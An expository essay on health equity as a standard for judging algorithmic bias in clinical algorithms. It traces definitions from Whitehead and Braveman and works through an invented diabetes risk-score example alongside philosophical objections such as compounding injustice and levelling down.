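# Health equity as a standard for judging algorithmic bias in medicine

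## What health equity means and how it came to be defined

Health equity is a standard that public health researchers use to identify which differences in health between people raise a question of justice. The definition most relevant to medical software is the absence of systematic, plausibly avoidable differences in health, or in the major influences on health, that leave a socially disadvantaged group even worse off. Researchers developed the idea in the 1990s and 2000s to compare rich and poor, women and men, and racial and ethnic groups. Writers on artificial intelligence in medicine have since adopted it as a test for algorithms. They argue that when a hospital's software serves a disadvantaged group worse than others, the failure can be an injustice as well as an error.

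### A risk score in two districts

Suppose a clinic uses a score to estimate each patient's chance of developing diabetes within five years. The score is a clinical algorithm, meaning any rule or model, from a simple equation to a language model, that informs decisions about patients. The clinic plans to offer a prevention programme to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, its decision threshold. It first runs the score on 1,000 patients from a wealthy district and 1,000 from a poor one, without acting on the results, and waits five years to see who develops diabetes. For simplicity, assume every score is either 5% or 30%.

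| | Wealthy district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 5% (no offer) | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, developed diabetes | 40 | 90 |
| Patients with a score of 30% (offer) | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, developed diabetes | 60 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 140 of 900 (16%) | 140 of 850 (16%) |

Among people who go on to develop the condition, the algorithm misses 40% in the wealthy district and 60% in the poor one (the false negative rate). Among people who do not develop it, the algorithm flags about 16% in both districts (the false positive rate). A clinic that compared only false positive rates would therefore miss the difference in false negatives.

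Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of patients given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. In the wealthy district, the scores match the outcomes exactly, since 40 is 5% of 800 and 60 is 30% of 200. In the poor district, the 30% score is accurate but the 5% score is too low, because 90 of the 800 people who received it fell ill, a little over 11%. This is above the clinic's threshold, so under its own rule the clinic should have made an offer to at least some of those patients.

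"Bias" can mean two things here. Statistical bias is a systematic deviation of an estimate from the true value, whoever is affected, and the low scores in the poor district have it. Algorithmic bias is a pattern in which the use of an algorithm systematically disadvantages some social groups, so it would begin only when the clinic started allocating places by the score. Either can occur without the other. A score that ran two points too high for every patient would be statistically biased, but it might not disadvantage one district relative to the other. Conversely, suppose a second model predicts very accurately who will miss an appointment, and a clinic double-books those slots. If people in the poor district miss more appointments because their bus is unreliable, those who do turn up will more often face a crowded session and a long wait, so the clinic's use of accurate predictions puts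 the poor district at a disadvantage.

The table does not show that the gap between the districts is unjust. Every number could have been the same if both districts had been equally prosperous, and the gap would then not have been a matter of health equity under the definition below.

### From Whitehead to the dispute at the World Health Organization

The most quoted definition comes from a paper that the British public health researcher Margaret Whitehead wrote in the early 1990s for the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO). It defines health inequities as differences in health that are unnecessary and avoidable, and also unfair and unjust. The journal version, Whitehead (1992), *The concepts and principles of equity and health*, separates the inevitable causes of health differences from the unnecessary ones and closes with seven principles for policymakers. Whitehead intended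 it as a nontechnical document to raise awareness among a wide audience. She explained "unfair" mostly through examples, such as the gap in children's life expectancy between social classes, or the gap in health between slums and affluent areas of the same city.

The early definition of health equity works well for readers who already agree about the examples. It offers little to those who do not, because it came without any ethical argument for why such health differences are unjust, as the bioethicist Blacksher points out in *What Is Health Equity?*. It also gave researchers no guidance on what to measure.

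In 1995 the WHO's headquarters in Geneva launched a global initiative on equity in health and health care, partly to help lower-income countries monitor their own gaps. Its documents defined the pursuit of equity in measurable terms, as minimising avoidable disparities in health and its determinants between groups of people with different levels of power, wealth or prestige. Much of the published history of what followed comes from *Health Disparities and Health Equity* (Braveman, 2006). Paula Braveman, a physician and researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, took part in that history, first writing for the initiative and later becoming a leading critic of its replacement.

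By 1999 new leadership in Geneva had ended the initiative. That July, Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk, then at the WHO, proposed in the organisation's *Bulletin* that health inequality should mean avoidable differences between individuals. Statisticians would rank people by health alone, without first grouping them by class, race or sex, with geography as a possible exception. Murray and colleagues argued that the usual comparisons between social groups prejudge the causes of ill health and hide differences within each group. Their method also needed no data broken down by social characteristics. The *World Health Report 2000* used the method to rank 107 countries by inequality in infant mortality.

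Two countries could have the same gap between their healthiest and sickest citizens even if illness affected rich and poor alike in one and almost only the poor in the other. A measure that compares individuals without grouping them would give both countries the same score. *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health* (Braveman, Krieger and Lynch, 2000) replied to Murray and colleagues in the *Bulletin*, and Braveman later summarized the critics' objection that the new method removed ethics and human rights from the measurement. She also worried that an agency could spend money earmarked for health disparities on conditions that mainly affect the well-off and still report that it was promoting equity. Measuring health differences across individuals has serious philosophical defenders, but new leaders at the WHO dropped the method when they arrived in 2003. *Health promotion, the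 social determinants of health, and urban health*, an analysis of WHO texts, found Whitehead's language in later documents, including the 2008 report of the Commission on Social Determinants of Health, which reserved "inequity" for systematic differences that reasonable action could avoid.

### The 2003 definition, clause by clause

Braveman's own alternative, written with the human rights scholar Sofia Gruskin, also appeared in 2003. *Defining equity in health* described equity as the absence of systematic disparities in health, or in its major social determinants, between groups that stand higher and lower in a social hierarchy. Braveman and Gruskin still took equity to mean justice, but they judged it by measurable disparities because people disagree about what is fair and those in power usually get to decide. They observe that in some countries where women have few rights, the authorities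 maintain that women's conditions suit their different capacities and roles. Comparing death rates or vaccination rates leaves less room for that kind of justification.

A disparity is systematic if its association with social advantage is significant and either frequent or persistent. Braveman credits this condition to the health services researcher Barbara Starfield. It excludes chance results and gaps that appear in only one bad year. In the invented clinic, 90 missed cases against 40 is a large gap, but one cohort at one clinic is weak evidence of a pattern. A careful evaluator would want to see the gap recur before calling it systematic.

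Social advantage means a group's position in a hierarchy of wealth, power or prestige. Braveman and Gruskin list groups defined by income, occupation, education, race, ethnicity, religion, gender, geography, age, disability and sexual orientation, and leave the list open. Researchers choose the groups from what they know about who has been advantaged in a society, before they compare the groups' health. Women in most industrialised countries outlive men by several years, but Braveman does not count this as a health disparity, because the disadvantaged group has the better health. Nor does she count the higher incidence of breast cancer among affluent white women than among Black women in the United States, which she treats as a different kind of public health problem. She does count the higher death rate among Black women who have the disease. People had seriously proposed that disparities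 programmes address the gaps in life expectancy and incidence. By Braveman's reasoning, a risk score that missed more patients in a wealthy district than in a poor one would be flawed but not inequitable.

The definition covers both health and its determinants. Health includes mental health, disability, suffering and quality of life as well as disease and death. The determinants include housing, working conditions, neighbourhoods and health care. Under health care, Braveman and Gruskin include the allocation of resources, the use and quality of services, and how a society pays for them. A clinical algorithm used to decide who gets a place in a prevention programme allocates health care, so a gap in who gets those places can count as a disparity years before any difference appears in blood sugar. Braveman adds that unequal care matters for this purpose where the best available evidence and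 judgment suggest that the care improves health. If the diabetes programme did nothing for those who attended, the poor district would lose little by missing it.

The reference group is the most advantaged one, such as the richest income band or the dominant racial or ethnic group. Every other group is compared with it, not only the worst-off. Braveman rejects two common alternatives. The first is the population average, which understates the gap when disadvantaged people are numerous. If 80% of a population is poor with a disease rate of 15%, and 20% is rich with a rate of 5%, the average is 13%. The poor then appear two points worse off than average, when they are ten points worse off than the rich. The second is whichever group is healthiest on a given measure. The US National Center for Health Statistics had moved to that method, which lets officials avoid naming advantaged groups. Braveman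 objects that it can steer disparities funding towards a privileged group that does poorly on one outcome.

To measure health disparities, researchers choose a health indicator, group people by social position, and compare each group with the top one, which serves as the reference. They calculate both the ratio and the difference between the groups' rates. Braveman illustrates this with infant mortality in the United States, which at the time was 14.4 deaths per 1,000 live births among African American babies and 5.7 among white babies. The ratio is about 2.5 and the difference is 8.7 deaths per 1,000. She recommends tracking both measures over time. They can change by different amounts; if both death rates halved, the difference would also halve but the ratio would stay the same.

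### Avoidable differences and unknown causes

Braveman and Gruskin removed Whitehead's word "avoidable" from the definition. They reasoned that calling a difference unjust already implies that somebody could avoid it, so the word adds nothing. Some of the worst inequities are hard to remove because they stem from a country's basic social and economic structure, and the word could wrongly suggest that they are less unjust for that reason. It also doesn't specify who must be able to avoid the difference. A poor country's government may be unable to close a gap that international agencies could close.

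Three years later Braveman brought the idea back in a weaker form, as "potentially avoidable". *Health disparities and health equity* (2011), which grew out of an advisory subcommittee for Healthy People 2020, the US government's ten-year programme of health goals, uses "plausibly avoidable". Some such condition seems necessary. Old people are a disadvantaged group in many societies and have worse health than the young, yet few would call all of that difference a disparity. But the condition is easy to meet. *What is health equity?* (Braveman, Arkin and colleagues, 2018) considers a gap avoidable if current science suggests that society could plausibly reduce it given the political will, and adds that a lack of will is no reason to call it unavoidable. Braveman had earlier warned against demanding empirical proof of avoidability, since whether a society can change something often depends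 on how hard it tries. A critic of the diabetes score could therefore call the gap a disparity without first building a better score, as long as there was good reason to think one was possible.

Braveman also does not require the causes of a health disparity to be known. Her main example is low birth weight, which is more common among Black infants in the United States than among white infants. When she wrote in 2006, the reasons were mostly unknown, and she concedes that nobody could therefore say whether the difference was in itself unfair. She still classes it as a health disparity because it is an important difference in health and adds to the burdens of an already disadvantaged group. Equity then requires giving high priority to research into the causes.

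The requirement to link a health gap to social causes has loosened over time. In 2003 Braveman and Gruskin did not require the immediate causes to be known, but current knowledge had to make it reasonable to believe that social determinants played an important part at some point. By 2011 the wording was that causality "need not be established", and in 2018 Braveman and colleagues described the omission of a causal requirement as deliberate. They prefer "inequity" for a gap known to come from unequal social opportunities, and "disparity" for one whose causes are unknown or disputed, such as the racial gap in premature birth. In their usage, "disparity" still suggests that something about the difference is suspect.

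Under this definition, an evaluator can report a health disparity as soon as the gap appears, before anyone knows its cause. This is useful for judging algorithms, because engineers may need months to learn why a model misses more patients in one group, and some never find out. Without knowing the cause, however, the evaluator does not know how to fix the disparity, and Braveman and Gruskin caution against inferring causes from associations. If health varies with income, the cause may be something that goes along with income, and equalising incomes might not close the gap.

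### The values behind the definition

Braveman considers it a strength of the definition that its users do not have to decide whether each difference is unfair. The moral judgment is made earlier, in choosing which groups to compare, and she supports that choice with two philosophical sources and a body of law.

Braveman takes from the American political philosopher John Rawls the view that a just society gives priority to improving the situation of its most disadvantaged members. She also borrows his thought experiment of the veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing whether they will be born into an advantaged family. On this argument, they would want the essentials of life to go to those who need them. Braveman counts health among those essentials. Rawls wrote little about health, and other philosophers, especially Norman Daniels, did most of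 the work of extending his theory to medicine.

A different reason comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that human development should be measured by people's capability to pursue a good life, not by their income. Braveman notes that health is among the best indicators of that capability. She therefore considers ill health among disadvantaged people especially unfair. People need health to work, study and escape poverty, so losing it helps keep them disadvantaged. In the invented clinic, a person in the poor district who develops diabetes that the programme might have prevented has fewer savings to fall back on, and perhaps no sick pay.

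Human rights law contributes the principle of non-discrimination and the right to the highest attainable standard of health, which the WHO's constitution proclaims. Public health officials had long complained that nobody could measure this right. Braveman and Gruskin proposed using the health of a society's most advantaged group as the standard, since whatever level that group has reached must be biologically possible and can therefore serve as a minimum target for everyone else. International agreements also help when dominant groups deny that women or ethnic minorities are disadvantaged, because advocates can cite an agreement that names those groups instead of proving the disadvantage each time.

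None of these sources provides the whole definition. A follower of Rawls could put the worst-off first without measuring the gap between them and the best-off, and a right to health belongs to individuals as much as to groups. The sources all reflect a concern for people who already have less, and the definition gives readers who lack that concern little reason to accept it.

### Opportunity, outcome and need

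Most American readers now meet a later definition, from a report for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity. *What Is Health Equity?* (Braveman, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) defined health equity as everyone having "a fair and just opportunity to be as healthy as possible", which requires a society to remove obstacles such as poverty and discrimination. For measurement, it added a second part, which defines health equity as reducing and ultimately eliminating disparities in health and its determinants that harm excluded or marginalised groups. The 2018 article keeps both parts. The first is for the general public, who had found the 2003 version difficult, and the second does most of what the 2003 version did.

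The two parts, opportunity and outcomes, differ slightly in meaning, because people with equally good chances may still differ in health through their genes or their choices. Someone who believes in equal opportunity can accept that, while someone who believes in equal outcomes, at least between groups, thinks more needs to be done wherever the rates differ. Suppose the clinic repaired its score, offered places to patients at equal risk in both districts and paid for the bus. Access to the programme would be much closer to equal, but diabetes might remain more common in the poor district for years because of diet, work and housing that no clinic controls.

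Braveman and colleagues deal with this by making equal opportunity the goal and using disparities to measure progress towards it. Researchers cannot observe opportunity directly, so they look at people's living conditions and the health that results. The 2018 article therefore treats equity as both a process, removing obstacles, and an outcome, ending disparities. This approach assumes that equal opportunities would make health outcomes converge, which is plausible for averages across large groups but less so for individuals. The phrase "as healthy as possible" allows for biological limits. A woman who cannot walk may never have her neighbours' mobility, but a well-designed wheelchair and accessible buses can make her far healthier than she would be without them, and society owes her that difference. The 2017 report also rules out closing gaps by worsening the health of those who are better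 off.

Horizontal and vertical equity are two principles for distributing care, a distinction Braveman traces to the economist Gavin Mooney, among others. Horizontal equity is equal treatment for equal need. Whitehead defined equity in health care this way, as equal access, use and quality for people with the same need. Vertical equity is different treatment for different need, which in practice means more care for those who need more. Braveman and colleagues endorse vertical equity in the 2017 report, arguing that people with the greatest needs and fewest resources require more effort, not equal effort. *An intersectionality framework for identifying relevant covariates in health equity research* makes the same point, citing earlier work to show that equal services for groups with unequal needs produce inequity.

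The diabetes score fails on both counts. It fails horizontally because some patients in the poor district had a true risk above 10% but a score of 5%, so they would not get a place that the clinic meant for people at their level of risk. The clinic would also offer 200 places in each district, although 150 people were going to develop diabetes in the poor district and 100 in the other. The poor district's greater need gave it a claim to more places.

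Both kinds of equity depend on someone being able to judge how much care a person needs. Mooney acknowledged that need is hard to define, and so did the health services researcher Lu Ann Aday, who wanted care to be allocated by need alone. The economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff compared four definitions of equity in health care (equal use, distribution according to need, equal access and equal health outcomes) and found that they conflict in practice, so a health service cannot count on achieving them all at once. A clinic that adopts a risk score is in effect using it to define need, so patients whose risk it understates will seem to need less care than they do.

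## The argument that biased results are unjust and not only inaccurate

When a clinic uses a score to decide who needs care, errors in the score affect who gets it. Many writers on medical AI therefore treat these errors as matters of justice. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026), which discusses software that monitors people continuously and prompts early treatment, describes algorithmic bias as a mechanism that turns unequal data into unequal prevention, not merely as a loss of accuracy. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a 2026 systematic review, calls reducing bias a moral obligation as well as a technical requirement.

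### The argument step by step

1. People need health for almost everything else they do, including work and study.
2. Some social groups already have less wealth, power or prestige than others.
3. The use of a particular algorithm systematically worsens the health or care of one of these groups relative to more advantaged groups.
4. Somebody could plausibly avoid the difference.
5. It is unjust to put an already disadvantaged group at a further, plausibly avoidable disadvantage in health, whether or not anyone intends it.
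6. The algorithm's results are therefore inequitable and unjust.

The first four premises are mainly empirical. In the diabetes clinic, the higher false negative rate in the poor district would strongly support the third, if the pattern recurred and the clinic used the score to allocate places. Assessing the fourth requires judging what a better model or a better-funded clinic could achieve. The third premise also leaves the baseline unspecified. An algorithm may worsen a group's care compared with the practice it replaced, or only compared with a better algorithm that nobody has built yet. Both can be unjust under the equity standard, but the case against the second depends much more on the claim that the difference is avoidable.

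The fifth premise is moral, and the argument fails without it, because a reader could accept every fact about the poor district and still regard the missed cases as bad luck. In support of the premise, *What Are Health Disparities and Health Equity?* (Braveman, 2014) cites the view of Norman Daniels and other ethicists that a society should distribute the resources people need for health according to need, rather than treat them as commodities like designer clothing or luxury cars. Some philosophers reject equality as a moral aim and would reject this premise too.

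The clause about intention comes from human rights law, which forbids discrimination in effect as well as on purpose. Braveman supports following it because intentions are hard to prove, and because structures that nobody now means to be discriminatory, such as a tax system that makes schools depend on local funding, may do more harm across a whole population than deliberate acts. A developer who never thought about race or income can therefore produce an inequitable result. Whether the developer is to blame is a separate question, which depends on what the developer knew and could have done.

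### A definition with injustice built in

Panch, Mattie and Atun (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias*, offered what they called the first definition of algorithmic bias for health systems. They say it occurs when using an algorithm compounds existing inequities based on, for example, class, race, gender or disability, and so makes health systems less equitable. Other definitions are looser, such as the one in Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, which covers performance or outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" and so can include a system that is only inaccurate.

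If bias means compounded inequity, biased algorithms are unjust almost by definition, and the dispute becomes whether a particular algorithm is biased. A critic has to show that an inequity already existed and that using the algorithm made it worse. A gap in error rates does not establish either point. This definition also seems to exclude an algorithm that reproduces an old inequity without enlarging it, such as a score that misses the same patients the clinic's doctors used to miss. Braveman's definition would still count that gap as a disparity.

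Panch and colleagues warn that treating bias as just a technical issue "will beget an engineering solution". They reason that the inequities behind biased data also determine who falls ill, who gets care and who survives. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Algorithmic Bias in Health Care Exacerbates Social Inequities*, Panch gives an example of such a solution, in which engineers remove fields such as race or gender from the data. The model can still pick up the same social pattern through other variables correlated with those fields, and removing them does not change the patients' circumstances.

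This objection is strong against deleting fields but weaker against engineering in general. Changing what a model predicts is also an engineering solution, and it addresses the source of the error in an algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. But to see the problem, an engineer has to know that less is spent on the care of people with poor access than their illness would suggest. Partly for this reason, Panch and colleagues want clinicians and members of under-represented groups on development teams.

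### Three aims that can conflict

A developer who accepts the argument still needs something to aim for. Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, propose three aims:

- **Equal patient outcomes.** In the weak form, disadvantaged and other patients benefit similarly from the model. In the strong form, both benefit and any gap in their outcomes also shrinks.
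- **Equal performance.** The model is equally accurate for both groups. This can mean equal sensitivity (the share of true cases the model finds), equal sensitivity and specificity together, or an equal chance that a positive prediction is right.
- **Equal allocation.** The model assigns resources to each group in proportion to its numbers, possibly after adjusting for relevant differences such as other illnesses.

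In the diabetes clinic example, making sensitivity equal across the two districts makes allocation unequal, before any adjustment for need. The original score leads to 200 offers per 1,000 patients in each district, but it misses many more cases in the poor district. Suppose engineers repair the score so that it finds 60% of future cases in both districts, and 30% of the people it flags would still go on to develop diabetes. For every 1,000 patients, the clinic must now offer 300 places in the poor district to reach 90 of its 150 future cases, and 200 in the wealthy district to reach 60 of 100.

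Outcomes depend on how well the programme works in each district. If it prevents half of the cases it reaches in the wealthy district but only a third in the poor one, where fewer people can leave work for the sessions, it prevents 30 cases in each. That meets the weak form of equal outcomes. But the wealthy district still has 70 cases and the poor one 120, a gap of 50, the same as with no programme. If the programme worked equally well in both places, it would prevent 45 cases in the poor district and the gap would fall to 35.

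Rajkomar and colleagues describe similar conflicts in hospitals. In one example, an alert warns staff when an inpatient is deteriorating but misses more African American patients. Lowering the alert threshold for these patients would equalise detection, but it would also cause more false alarms, and clinicians might learn to ignore alerts about them. In another example, a model decides which patients with chest pain should have an emergency heart procedure. If doctors in the past sent too few African American women for it, a model that matches the historical record perfectly will also send too few. This is label bias, and accuracy measures will not reveal it because they are calculated from the same flawed record. Equal allocation could correct the pattern, but the procedure team might be called in for some women who do not need it.

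Rajkomar and colleagues consider equal outcomes the most important aim, though they concede that outcomes are hard to predict before a model is in use. A hospital can check for equal performance and equal allocation in advance. These checks are best understood as early evidence about outcomes, and a hospital that meets both standards still has to find out whether patients got better.

### Which kinds of bias matter morally

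A model can perform worse for almost any set of people, such as left-handed patients or patients seen on Tuesdays. In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and Keeling (2022) distinguish three notions of bias to explain why only some of these differences in performance are a moral concern.

In the formal sense, an algorithm is biased if its predictions are less accurate for patients who have some property than for those who lack it. The property can be anything, such as playing golf. If an algorithm were less accurate for golf players, that would be a flaw in the model but not necessarily a moral wrong.

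The substantive notion of bias concerns why an algorithm fails for a group. Grote and Keeling imagine a skin-cancer classifier that is 20% less accurate for Black patients because its training images included too few Black patients. Skin colour explains this failure in a way that another trait those patients happened to share would not. Grote and Keeling identify under-representation as one of three sources of bias. The second is human bias, as when doctors undertreat Black patients' pain and their decisions become training data. The third is problem formulation, in which developers define the target in a way that disadvantages a group.

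Normative bias is bias that makes an algorithm morally objectionable. It must involve a property that matters morally, such as race or gender, and it must affect whether people are treated fairly. Grote and Keeling use the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, which requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. In medicine, needing a resource gives a person a claim to it. An algorithm that estimates need less accurately for one group will therefore tend to distribute care unfairly.

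This account does not fit the golf example well. A golfer with an undetected tumour needs treatment as much as anyone, so by Broome's reasoning the golfer has an unsatisfied claim. Need alone does not explain why the failure would be worse if it affected Black patients. To explain that, Grote and Keeling need a further reason to give some groups special weight. Under the equity standard, the reason is that those groups are already disadvantaged.

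### Four cases

Under an accuracy standard, an algorithm is at fault when its predictions are wrong, whoever is affected. Under an anti-discrimination standard, it is at fault when patients fare worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, whether their group is advantaged or disadvantaged. This standard can forbid both direct discrimination, which uses the characteristic itself, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group without good justification. Four hypothetical cases show where these standards differ from the equity standard.

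- **Random corruption:** a software fault garbles 2% of risk scores, at the same rate in every group.
- **Missed fractures:** white people are the advantaged group in a country, but a fracture detector misses more fractures in white patients because its developers trained it at a hospital where most patients were Black.
- **Early discharge:** a hospital accurately predicts which patients could go home soonest and sends them its few case managers, who help to prevent delays. Patients from poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods tend to stay longer, so most of the help goes to patients from richer, mainly white ones.
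- **Inflated risk:** a diabetes score overstates the risk of every patient from a disadvantaged ethnic minority by five points. More of them enter a useful prevention programme that has places to spare, and the gap in diabetes narrows.

| Case | Accuracy standard | Anti-discrimination standard | Equity standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | Faulty | No objection | No disparity, unless some groups recover from the error less easily |
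| Missed fractures | Faulty | Objectionable | A flaw, but not a disparity |
| Early discharge | No fault | Not direct discrimination, possibly indirect | Inequitable |
| Inflated risk | Faulty | Objectionable if ethnicity raises the score | Acceptable in its effect, if the extra care helps and nobody loses out |

Random errors can harm poor patients more than wealthy ones. A wealthy patient with an inaccurate score may pay for a second test, while a poor patient waits until symptoms appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also reports Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that an arbitrary error is not a moral concern in itself, but can become one when it shuts a person out of an important opportunity everywhere. If every hospital in a region bought the same software and it failed on the same patients, those patients could not avoid the error by going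 to another hospital there.

The missed fractures are the hardest case for the equity standard because the white patients are in pain and the error is systematic and fixable. Braveman discusses a comparable example, a serious outbreak confined to an affluent community, and says it deserves attention for reasons other than equity. The standard does not require a hospital to ignore these patients, but it gives the hospital no reason to help them, so a hospital that used no other standard could leave the error in place. Some of the white patients will also be poor, and a comparison by race alone would not show this.

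Early discharge is the clearest case for the equity standard, because every prediction is correct. Rajkomar and colleagues based the example on work at University of Chicago Medicine, where data scientists and members of the diversity and equity committee identified the problem together. An anti-discrimination standard might also object to the indirect effect, though the hospital could reply that freeing beds quickly justifies it. Under the equity standard, the gap is still a disparity even if the policy is efficient, though efficiency may count when the hospital weighs equity against its other aims.

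Whether overstating a patient's risk is unjust depends on the decision the prediction is used to make. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish "polar" decisions, in which nearly everyone prefers one result, from decisions that balance benefit against harm for each patient. Offering a place in a prevention programme is a polar decision, so overstating risk helps the people it affects. If a high score led instead to a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding, overstating risk would expose the minority patients to a danger they had no reason to accept. If the programme had a fixed number of places, each additional minority patient would displace someone else, perhaps someone at higher risk, and Braveman's definition does not permit narrowing a gap by worsening the health of those who are better off.

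Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend a milder version of this argument. They discuss a model by Pierson and colleagues that predicts patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. Doctors usually grade such X-rays on a scale developed in a white British population in the 1960s, which accounts for only a small part of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients report. Pierson and colleagues trained their model on a more diverse group of patients, and it accounts for much more of this extra pain. Grote and Keeling assume for the sake of argument that the model is less accurate for white patients. They conclude that a hospital may use such a model if the final diagnoses doctors make with its help are fair. That condition protects white patients too, so Grote and Keeling's position lies between the equity standard and the anti-discrimination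 standard.

### What the equity framing changes in practice

Suppose the diabetes clinic's engineers have time for one repair before launch. One option would find 30 more future cases in the wealthy district, and the other would find 25 more in the poor district. A developer minimising total errors would choose the first. A developer applying the equity standard would choose the second, even though it would miss five more cases overall. Heather Mattie accepts this kind of trade-off in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health interview, saying that developers give up some overall accuracy to improve accuracy across groups. The standard does not specify how large a loss would be too much.

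A measure called HEAL quantifies a related priority by scoring whether a model performs better for groups whose health is worse. A 2025 review, *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reports a HEAL score of 92.1% for groups defined by sex, but 0.0% for older adults with skin conditions other than cancer. HEAL can conflict with Braveman's definition, because a socially advantaged group may have worse health than a disadvantaged one.

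The framing also extends responsibility beyond the people who wrote the code. In the early-discharge case, the hospital's managers chose to give the help to patients who would leave soonest, and the developers did what the hospital asked. Grote and Keeling argue that biased software can fully explain an unfair decision when it allocates hospital beds automatically, but only partly when a doctor makes the final decision, because the doctor also failed to notice and correct the bias. Panch and colleagues also want governments to set standards of fairness and regulate the algorithms that health systems use.

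Repairing the model is sometimes unnecessary. Grote and Keeling call a diagnostic algorithm's lower accuracy for a minority "morally uninteresting" if doctors know its extent and properly account for it in treatment. They admit in their second paper that this is difficult in practice, since many models are opaque and doctors have little time.

In other cases, such as the early-discharge model, there is no error to correct, but the hospital could use the same predictions differently and send case managers to the patients likely to stay longest. Green (2022) argues more generally in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that analysing one decision procedure in isolation can lead to "fair" models that worsen oppression. A hospital that accepted this criticism would also examine what happens to patients before and after the prediction. Rajkomar and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor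 outcomes after launch and consider a formal trial, such as introducing the model to different wards in stages.

### Does "injustice" add anything to "harmful error"?

A sceptic might say that the word "injustice" adds nothing. If a score misses people who then fall ill, that is reason enough to fix it, and calling the failure unjust only makes the debate more heated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as unsettled whether errors from flawed data are a problem of fairness or only of accuracy.

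The early-discharge case shows that "harmful error" is too narrow, because the harm there involves no error. The sceptic can broaden the term to "harmful use" and point out that a missed diagnosis often does more damage to a poor patient, who has fewer resources to cope with it. Counting harm carefully would therefore already favour disadvantaged groups in many cases. This reply is strong and probably covers most of the decisions a hospital faces.

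The two views still differ over how harm is distributed. A new algorithm might reduce the total number of missed cases but leave some patients worse off, mostly from groups that were already disadvantaged. Someone who considers only total harm should welcome it. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* (2026) draws on Rawls and on the duty of non-discrimination in human rights law to argue that better aggregate outcomes are not enough in such a case. Calling the result unjust therefore adds a claim about who may be made worse off for the sake of an overall improvement. A reader who rejects the fifth premise will not accept that claim, whatever else is learned about the algorithm.

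### Is society at fault and not the algorithm?

Others accept that the gap is unjust but deny that the algorithm contributes to it. They argue that if poor housing makes people ill, an accurate score only reflects the result.

The comparison suits a score that nobody acts on, but *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) examines what changes when someone does act. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate women's work, from injustice that accurate data record, as when underfunded schools leave people with fewer skills. The published version (Hellman, 2023) emphasises that correcting the data can help only with the first kind. In one of Hellman's examples, a life insurer charges a victim of domestic abuse more because she is more likely to die. The insurer did not abuse her, but by taking the abuse as its reason for charging more,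 it extends the harm from her body to her finances. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and considers it a moral reason against an action, though other reasons can outweigh it. By the same logic, a hospital compounds injustice if it withholds case managers from patients because bad housing prolongs their stays.

Other philosophers doubt that the duty exists in the form Hellman gives it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, argues that part of its intuitive appeal comes from a different duty. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, is also sceptical. An earlier abstract by Eidelson for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) outlined the alternative view that the greater concern is decision procedures sustaining or worsening future patterns of inequality, regardless of the past wrongs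 a particular person has suffered.

Eidelson's reply suits the equity standard better than Hellman's. Under Hellman's, a critic must trace a patient's condition to an earlier wrong to show that a hospital compounds an injustice, but Braveman's definition deliberately does not require a known cause. Under Eidelson's, a critic can identify a pattern that keeps a disadvantaged group in worse health without knowing that history. The objection is still right about remedies, because where housing or low pay causes most of the gap, developers can stop their software from widening it, but closing it is mainly a task for governments and employers.

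## Objections to the standard from ethics and politics

The argument that biased results are unjust depends on the premise that it is unjust to put an already disadvantaged group at a further, plausibly avoidable disadvantage in health. Some critics think this premise gives too much weight to gaps between groups. Others accept it but think that a fairness test for software does not address the larger injustice.

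### Levelling down

The diabetes clinic could quickly equalise its false negative rates by levelling down. Its score misses 60% of future cases in the poor district and 40% in the wealthy one. If engineers changed 20 correct high scores in the wealthy district to low ones, the rate would be 60% in both. Twenty people who are going to develop diabetes would lose their places in the programme, and nobody in the poor district would benefit.

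Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, used cases of this kind to challenge the belief that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, removing an inequality must make things better in at least one way, however it is done. Blinding everyone who can see would then be good in one way, because it would end the inequality between the sighted and the blind, even though it would do nothing for the blind. Many people find this impossible to believe. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they agree that blinding the sighted would be wrong overall. To press the objection, a critic has to claim that it would not be good in any way.

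Parfit points out that deontic egalitarians avoid the problem. Unlike telic egalitarians, who believe that inequality makes the world worse, they believe only that it can be unjust for people to produce or maintain it. They can hold that the worse-off have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. The health equity standard fits the deontic view better, since Braveman grounds it partly in human rights and the 2017 report for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation forbids closing gaps by worsening the health of the better-off. But that ban is an addition to the basic definition of health equity as the absence of disparities, and the definition alone would not stop the clinic from changing the 20 scores.

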